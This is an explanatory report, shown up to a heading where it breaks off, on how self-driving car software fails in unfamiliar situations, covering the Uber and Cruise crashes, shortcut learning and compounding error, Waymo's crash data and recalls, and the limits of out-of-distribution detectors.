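On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing. The car hit and killed her. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed what the system had made of her from its recorded data:

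| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
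| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its category. For example, it would normally expect a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's category changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It also treated anything in the category "other" as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to travel along the next lane. It therefore didn't predict that she would be in front of the car until the last moments.

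The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB links this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside marked crossings. Even if the system had classified her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her a goal at that location. It could still have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The Tempe crash was only partly a case of forced classification, because the system could classify an object as "other". But it then predicted that the object would stay where it was, which was as wrong as classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes. The location was familiar, since Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

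The car had time to stop. Within the system's braking limits, stopping from 44 mph takes about 40 metres, a distance the car covered in roughly two seconds at that speed, so a correct prediction within the first three seconds after detection would have been early enough. When the system did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, a precaution Uber had added against false alarms. By then it could not avoid the collision, and its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds while a television show streamed on her phone.

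Volvo, which built the car, simulated what its ordinary emergency braking would have done if Uber's system had not switched it off. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system only had to recognise that something was on a collision course and brake.

### Shortcut learning

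A network can also get the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Researchers call this shortcut learning (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). The trouble Koopman's team found with yellow clothing is an example. If the training images contain hardly any yellow coats, a network that takes yellow to mean a sign will rarely be wrong in training. This would matter most for road workers, who wear bright colours so that drivers notice them.

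Shortcuts are hard to find by looking at a model's successes. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for them by adding, moving and removing objects in a planner's input and watching how its planned path changed. *Fail2Drive* then ran similar tests in closed loop. When a construction site blocked the lane, PlanT 2.0 scored a perfect 100 with traffic cones at the side. Without the cones it scored zero, although it still received the exact position of the large warning sign. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to zero when the sign was missing.

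The shortcut can also cause unnecessary swerves. PlanT 2.0 swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line, roughly where a cone would be, even though the mailbox was not in the way. Both planners had apparently learned to change lanes in response to certain objects rather than when their own lane was blocked.

The most extreme test put a wall across the road, in most cases with a full-size photograph of a road printed on it. The scores of the four strongest models fell from around 100 to zero. The photograph could fool a camera, but TransFuser++ did not react even though it also has lidar, which measures distance regardless of what is printed on a wall.

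If every blocked lane in the training data has cones and every set of cones marks a blocked lane, the rules "avoid cones" and "avoid blocked lanes" make the same number of errors on that data, so training on it gives no basis for choosing between them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the data has to include cases where the two rules disagree, such as a blocked lane without cones.

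### Causal confusion

A planner that learns by copying people can learn a shortcut in which it treats an effect of an action as the cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to brake from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. The first model learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly, but the light is an effect of braking, so when the model drives by itself, the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. The second model has less information, but it drives well because it has to find the real cause of braking, such as a pedestrian.

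A model can learn to repeat the driver's previous action even without seeing a brake light, as long as it can tell what the driver was doing a moment ago. Suppose a recording has ten images a second, and the driver always brakes, or stays off the brake, for at least three seconds at a time. A model that repeats the previous action will be right on at least 29 of every 30 images, or about 97%. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which are the moments that matter. If it starts driving with the brake off, it will never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

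De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. A model given this information predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared planners with and without a record of their own past positions. The planner with the record better predicted human driving outside its training data, but it drove about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions on average, against 1.3 for the other. The results varied a lot between runs.

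These experiments are old and were run in simulation, but the reason for the failure still applies to any planner that learns only from recordings, because recordings contain the driver's actions and their effects together. On the road, a car with this fault might stay put when the light turns green, since in the recordings a car that was stationary a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still stationary.

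De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information beyond the recordings. They train one network to act on many guesses about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then find the right guess by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the guesses disagree. In the dashboard example, switching the light on by hand would be enough to show that it isn't a cause, because the expert would ignore it.

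### Compounding error

Even a planner that has learned the right causes makes small errors, and each one changes its next input. If a car enters a bend slightly late, it ends up a little too far out and at a slightly wrong angle. Careful human drivers rarely get into that position, so the recordings rarely show it. The planner is therefore more likely to make another error there, which takes the car further out.

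Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step while the car is in situations the human driver would have been in, and let each bad step cost one unit. If errors had no lasting effect, the expected cost over $T$ steps would be $\epsilon T$. In the worst case, the first error takes the car somewhere it never recovers from. An error at step $t$ then spoils all of the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected cost is at most

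$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is within Ross and Bagnell's bound of $\epsilon T^2$.

Suppose a planner makes errors at a rate of $\epsilon = 0.001$ per decision over a drive of $T = 100$ decisions, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. If the errors have no lasting effects, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1. If they do, it can be about 5, because roughly one drive in ten contains an error and on average half of that drive is still to come. The general bound is 10. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the other two. The larger figures describe a worst case, and a planner that has learned to steer back after a small error can stay close to 0.1.

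An open-loop test can't detect this problem, because the recording puts the car back in the human driver's position at every step. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that leading end-to-end models completed 86% to 95% of turns on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that scores four-second plans. In closed-loop simulations reconstructed from real driving data, which can run for 20 to 100 seconds, the tested models passed only 36% of turns on average, and the best passed 68%, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

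Some of this gap may have other causes, such as flaws in the reconstructed images, but the effect of further training suggests that compounding error causes much of it. One planner's pass rate rose from 19% to 51% after offline training, and to 76% after closed-loop training, in which the planner's mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

### Overconfidence far from the training data

A car could limit the damage from all these errors by slowing down when it is unsure. For that, its confidence would have to fall in unfamiliar situations, and often it doesn't. The reason is easiest to see in a toy model that classifies roads as dry or wet from one number $x$, the amount of water. Let typical dry roads have $x=-1$ and typical wet roads $x=1$, and suppose the model has learned the formula

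$$P(\text{wet}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3x}}.$$

A classifier that labels roads as wet or dry gives a 95% probability that a typical wet road is wet. For a damp road with $x=0$, it gives 50%, which sensibly reflects the uncertainty. But for a flooded road with $x=4$, it gives a probability of more than 99.999% that this is an ordinary wet road. The flood is far outside the training data, but it is on the "wet" side of the boundary, and the formula gives higher confidence the farther an input is from the boundary.

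Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. The results of *Fail2Drive* fit this warning, although it measured driving rather than confidence. In unfamiliar situations, the models mostly kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting. At a completely blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its way but still planned to drive at full speed.

### San Francisco, October 2023

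An accident in San Francisco shows what can happen when a car acts on a wrong conclusion without checking it. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

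Before the accident, the car had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly. Almost five seconds before the car hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. After the Nissan hit her, the car classified her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began to brake about half a second after she landed, because it detected that something occupied the space ahead, and struck her at 18.6 mph.

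The car then had to classify the collision as front, rear, left or right, using its latest tracking data. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. So the system classified the collision as a side impact.

The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there if it had registered a frontal collision with a person. It mistook the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept it from recognising this. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify them. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the system treated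 as a fault in the car.

The car went wrong because it acted on an incorrect position for the woman, not because of forced classification. After a collision, the system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, which is a much safer default than Uber's "other". Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification made no difference to what the car did next. The public version of the analysis doesn't say how confident the system was, so calling the error overconfidence is an interpretation. But the car had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, which should have raised doubt.

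Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the car could have avoided it by braking as soon as the pedestrian landed in its lane, and that it had sped up while she was still crossing in front of it. Both agree that an attentive human driver would have known there had been a collision and would not have driven on without looking.

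The pull-over was supposed to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In San Francisco, the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over when remote staff connected to it, within five seconds of the impact.

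## What does the record of driverless cars on public roads show?

The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco show how a driving system can fail, but measuring how often it does requires the record of a whole fleet. Waymo's crash figures, for which it publishes the data, show that its cars are in far fewer crashes that injure people per mile than human drivers are. But its cars have also driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes, and California banned them from its freeways in November 2026.

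### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In September, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The table compares the number of crashes with the number expected from human drivers. The counts in its first three rows were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

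| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury, motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |
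| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so if the expected number of 58 is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The reduction in injuries of any kind is smaller, but it is based on many more crashes.

The expected numbers come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road the company's cars use. They also gave more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. They counted every crash in which something touched a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

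Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human rate to compensate, which favours Waymo in the comparison. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The researchers made no such adjustment for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags. Human drivers probably under-report those crashes more than Waymo does, which would make the comparison slightly unfair to Waymo.

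Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%. This is a useful check on the injury figures because driverless cars often travel empty between passengers, so a crash has fewer people to injure, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

An earlier comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The newer figures use the same method on almost five times the distance and are about the same or slightly better, so the advantage has lasted through a large expansion of the fleet. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, which make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes.

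### What do the crash figures leave out?

Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. The 95% figure therefore excludes the roads where the cars have had their most persistent trouble. Waymo also gives no separate figure for deaths because it considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes.

None of the five areas gets much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right one for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

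The figures are also averages over the situations the cars happened to meet, so they can hide failures in rare ones. The average is the right measure for the total number of injuries, and on that measure the case for the cars is strong, but it is a weaker guide to how they will drive in new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes an expansion to 15 US cities in which the cars keep meeting situations they have no set response for.

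Finally, a dangerous manoeuvre that hurts nobody doesn't appear in the crash figures. Driving past a stopped school bus, for example, is dangerous because a child might step out, but usually no child does. For such cases one has to look at recalls.

### What goes into a recall?

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports the defect and its planned fix to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For Waymo, which owns all its cars, a recall usually means a software update, which Waymo has sometimes installed on every car before it files the report. The explanations in these reports are Waymo's own.

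*Waymo Llc Safety Recalls* lists six recalls from 2024 to August 2026, and Waymo filed two more in November. The first three followed collisions with objects. The first came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in December 2023. The pickup was being towed backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. The second came after a car hit a utility pole in an alley in 2024, because the software had assigned too little risk to hitting it. The third, for collisions with gates and chains across the road, covered 1,212 systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

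The five later recalls are more varied, and most of the events behind them involved no collision. In some, the system failed to recognise the situation. In others, it recognised the situation but responded wrongly, or followed one rule when another should have taken priority.

### Unrecognised closures in Phoenix

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such event on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each case, the car did not recognise the closure signs.

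The roadworks were planned in advance, so the cars could in principle have received information about them without having to read a sign. Waymo first restricted freeway driving and then changed its operations, partly to give the cars better information about closures. This kind of fix works even if the recognition software doesn't improve, but only if someone has announced the roadworks.

The five events on a single day also show how driverless cars differ from human drivers. If one driver in a thousand overlooks a sign, the next driver will probably see it. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so if one car misses a sign in certain conditions, the next is likely to miss it too. The two collisions with the towed pickup fit this pattern. Further failures of this kind therefore reveal little new, but each one puts people at risk again.

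### Detected floods and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to drive through, slowed, and continued into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a broader defect in which the cars, on faster roads, might slow but not stop for a lane that could be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

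A flooded road was one of Koopman's examples of a situation far from the training data. Waymo's system noticed the water but only slowed down, as would be suitable for a large puddle, when it should have stopped. The simulated cars in *Fail2Drive* had a similar weakness at completely blocked roads.

Waymo's filing does not explain why the software continued. One possible reason is that another vehicle might hit a car that stops on a fast road. That would also explain why the defect is limited to faster roads.

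On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't change how the cars respond to water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had yet to supply a final remedy. Such restrictions take effect immediately and don't require the car to judge the water's depth. But they depend on predicting where floods will occur, and weather forecasts don't predict floods from burst water mains.

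The other failure of response involved a police officer directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car obeyed the officer's directions, then something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

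The car had therefore recognised that a person in the road was directing traffic and not just standing there, which seems the hardest part. It seems to have gone wrong by treating the instruction as valid only while it could detect the officer. A human driver knows that "stop" still applies when a truck passes in front of the person who gave the signal. Waymo completed its software update for this problem on 6 November 2026, before it filed the recall. Uber's software in Tempe had a comparable fault, since it discarded its record of the woman's movement whenever it changed her category.

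### The wrong rule for school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for such a bus sometimes drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why unusually clearly.

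Waymo had designed its system to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing cars to pass stopped school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus was still stopped and children might be crossing.

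In the first event that Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company distributed a fix so that the rule about staying put for a school bus would override the rule about getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 systems.

More pictures of school buses would not have solved this problem, because the cars had recognised the bus. They failed because they applied a rule about priority vehicles too broadly. Moving out of a bus's way makes sense when the bus is trying to pull out, but not when it has stopped to let children cross. Engineers had added the rule deliberately, so the failure did not require a vision-language model or any other source of world knowledge.

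The case also supports Koopman, Kane and Black's argument that a count of safe miles should restart after every software change. The feature had been harmless while it used the old predictions. An improvement elsewhere in the system made it dangerous, and no one could have detected that danger from the miles driven before August.

Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and pointed out that the cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. The point about detection is sensible, but the absence of collisions adds little to it, because Waymo linked only 12 police citations to the fault. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 passes without a collision would be consistent with a collision in as many as one pass in five. The real risk is surely much lower, but 12 cases are too few to show how much lower.

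Waymo also could not solve the problem by removing the rule about priority vehicles. In July 2026 NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop blocking emergency crews and to make changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio WOOD's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). A car has to move for a fire engine and stay still for a school bus, and a fix that makes it more likely to do one could make it worse at the other.

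### The wrong hazard on the freeway

A similar conflict contributed to the freeway recall. On 18 May 2026, about a month after the events in Phoenix, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the trouble started as the car approached a place where the lanes merged.

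In its filing, Waymo said that the system had wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, had not recognised the roadworks, or both. It did not say how many of the seven cars recognised the closure and entered it anyway. In any that did, the software apparently treated the cones as one hazard among several and gave more weight to avoiding another, such as a conflict with merging traffic. A human driver might also swerve between cones to avoid a crash, but would then try to leave the closed lane instead of continuing at speed.

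Waymo suspended freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

### Did the school bus repair hold?

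In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars handle school buses, after media reports that one had driven around a school bus in Georgia. The most persistent complaints came from the Austin Independent School District in Texas. The district described, in a letter quoted by Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a car that drove off just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

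The Robot Report adds that five of the incidents in the district's letter happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The fix did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of these five may have involved the old software. The district asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were loading and unloading. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

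Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that by early January 2026 the district knew of 20 illegal passes during that school year. WIRED reported in March 2026 that the district had also tried to help train the cars to stop for its buses. In principle this was a good way to collect examples that are slow to accumulate in ordinary driving, because a school can park a bus, switch on its lights and extend its stop arm as often as the engineers want. But these examples mainly teach a system to recognise the signals, and the fault Waymo had identified was in what the car did after recognising them.

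On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when every car already had the fix, so a slow rollout can't explain those incidents.

The recall did not end the illegal passes, but it may have reduced them. The first known incident came only eight weeks before the end of the rollout, while the period after the fix covers almost a year, including roughly 35 weeks of school. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly number would have fallen by about two-thirds. If the number of cars also grew, the improvement per car would be larger. Judging the fix properly would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

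The remaining incidents might also have another cause. The recall dealt with cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on because of a mistaken prediction. A car that never recognises the stop arm, or loses sight of it behind another vehicle, would need a different repair. Waymo included other improvements to how its cars behave around school buses in the same update but did not describe them.

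### Why did California ban the cars from its freeways?

The freeway repair worked for a few months at most. According to Rivers, Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 6 November 2026, and in three more on 9 November. In those three, the cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

A day later, a Waymo car met a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so crews can work on the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its path.

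Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Having some idea of why a police officer might drive like that was enough, without knowing a specific rule. It is unclear from reports of the incident how to classify the car's failure. Its software may not have recognised that the police were holding back traffic, or it may have recognised an emergency vehicle and tried to get out of its way, as it did with the school buses.

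The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from operating or testing on freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, that this was an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that it had continued after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

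Waymo then took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November it filed the recall for closed lanes (26E086) and the one for manual traffic control. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. The June recall also listed 3,871, so that report may have reused the figure.

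Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and at the end of November it was still working on a fix. For now, the cars stay off freeways to avoid the problem, much as they stay off certain roads in bad weather to avoid floods.

The published figures show that the June software was not a complete repair, but it may still have helped. The cars may have driven many more freeway miles in October than in May, and Waymo has not published a rate of incidents per construction zone. The category "a closed freeway lane" includes a sign at the top of a ramp, a row of cones in the next lane and perhaps a police car weaving across the road. The car needs to detect something different in each case, so a repair that works for the cones may do nothing for the police car.

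The recalls suggest that even a familiar hazard can have its own long tail of rare variations. Everybody knows about roadworks and school buses, and Waymo's cars meet them often, so they look like surprises that a developer can find and fix one by one. Mobileye's proposal to search for many variations of a named scenario addresses this difficulty, although someone would first have to think of the traffic break as a variation.

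### Tesla's different design and different problems

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Unlike Waymo's system, it is end-to-end, relies on cameras without lidar, and requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which cars using the system had entered stretches of road with poor visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog or dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. These look like failures of recognition under new conditions, and radar or lidar might have made them less likely.

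A second investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns reports that the system drove through red lights and into oncoming lanes. Red lights are among the most common things in driving data, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main explanation. As with Waymo's school buses, the system may have failed to recognise the signal, or recognised it and driven on anyway. An end-to-end network makes it harder to tell which, because it need not contain a separate rule that engineers can inspect and give higher priority.

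These investigations can't show which company's design is safer. Tesla's drivers correct many of the system's mistakes before anything happens, which hides faults that would be obvious in a driverless car. But the second investigation covers several hundred times as many cars as Waymo operates, so even a very rare fault is likely to appear in at least one of them.

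## Can a car recognise an unfamiliar situation, and what can it do then?

A car that can't handle every situation could still be fairly safe if it recognised when a situation was new to it and responded cautiously. The best detectors now pick out strange objects on a road with very few false alarms, but they mostly miss new combinations of ordinary objects. Even a correct alarm helps only if the car has a safe response, and some of Waymo's cars lacked one during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

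### Scoring unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each scene, or for each pixel of an image, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence. If the software gives a loose horse a 40% probability of being a vehicle, 35% of being a pedestrian and 25% of being a cyclist, no category stands out, and the detector can treat that as a warning. This score takes almost no computation, but it fails whenever the network gives a high probability to the wrong category.

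A detector can also measure how far a scene is from the training data. It takes the network's internal features $f$, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and compares them with the average $\mu$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the same features in training:

$$D = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, it is simply the number of standard deviations from the average.

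Confidence and distance scores can flag different roads, as the toy classifier of wet and dry roads shows. It measured water on a scale where a typical dry road is at −1 and a typical wet road at 1. If the two kinds of road are equally common and vary normally around these values, the classifier's formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.8. A damp road at 0 is then an unremarkable 1.2 standard deviations from either average, but the classifier's confidence drops to 50%. A flooded road at 4 is 3.7 standard deviations from the average wet road, but the confidence is above 99.999%. A detector that uses both scores could flag both roads, though it would still miss Koopman's oily dry road.

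Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. Training makes the outputs similar where data is plentiful, but elsewhere each network tends to extrapolate differently. However, the networks can all learn the same shortcut. If they all rely on traffic cones to detect a blocked lane, they will all classify a blocked lane without cones as clear.

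Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an image is, using a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. The network will usually rebuild a horse badly if it was not trained on horses, and the difference between the image and the copy serves as the score. But some ordinary things, such as dense foliage, are also hard to rebuild.

Elhafsi and colleagues describe further methods that check whether a car's sensors agree with one another and whether its conclusions stay consistent over time. Such checks might have detected the wall with a printed road in *Fail2Drive*, where the lidar data would conflict with the camera image, and the Uber car's constantly changing classification of the woman in Tempe.

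### What an error rate means on the road

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%.

A more practical figure is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. One sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar examples, then counts what share of the familiar ones also set it off. A rate of 5% may sound good, but unfamiliar scenes are rare. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the probability that an alarm is correct is

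$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about one in 530. In 10,000 scenes, the detector will probably catch the one that matters, but it will also raise about 500 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

A detector that checks the road twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 360 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help less than one might hope, because successive images show nearly the same scene, and whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause the next.

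### How good are current detectors?

Several public benchmarks test whether a detector can mark the pixels of a strange object in a photograph of a road. *OoDDINO* (2025) compares methods on one of these, the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, which shows real obstacles on real roads. Its table gives average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over all thresholds for flagging a pixel.

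| Method | What it adds or measures | False alarms at 95% detection | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017) | Classifier confidence | 10.36% | 40.34% | 90.82% |
| Mahalanobis (2018) | Distance from training features | 11.24% | 56.57% | 96.75% |
| SynBoost (2021) | Difference from a regenerated image, with uncertainty | 31.02% | 60.58% | 96.21% |
| RPL (2023) | Practice on foreign objects pasted into road scenes | 2.52% | 70.61% | 99.39% |
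| *OoDDINO* | A stage that first locates suspicious objects, added to RPL | 0.06% | 93.12% | 99.42% |

The last two methods have almost the same AUROC, although one raises about 40 times as many false alarms. A high AUROC can also hide serious misses. An AUROC of 99.42% means that, on average, the detector scores 0.58% of normal pixels as more anomalous than a given anomalous pixel. For the 95% of anomalous pixels that are easiest to detect, the figure is at most 0.06%, so for the hardest 5% it must average about 10%. Those pixels may be just the blurred edges of objects, but they could also be entire small obstacles.

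Results also vary a lot between benchmarks. On RoadAnomaly, which has only 60 images, *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.11% for the same method and 61.55% for its own, which needs no special training for the task. Such methods have since improved. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 2.89% on another benchmark without retraining the network. A detector that also uses language, in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), reached 2.3% on the Fishyscapes images with artificially inserted objects.

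These rates are per pixel, so they can't be converted directly into false alarms per scene. In an image of two million pixels, 0.06% is about 1,200 pixels. They would be easy to ignore if they were scattered across the image, but could look like an obstacle if they formed a single patch.

### Why new combinations escape

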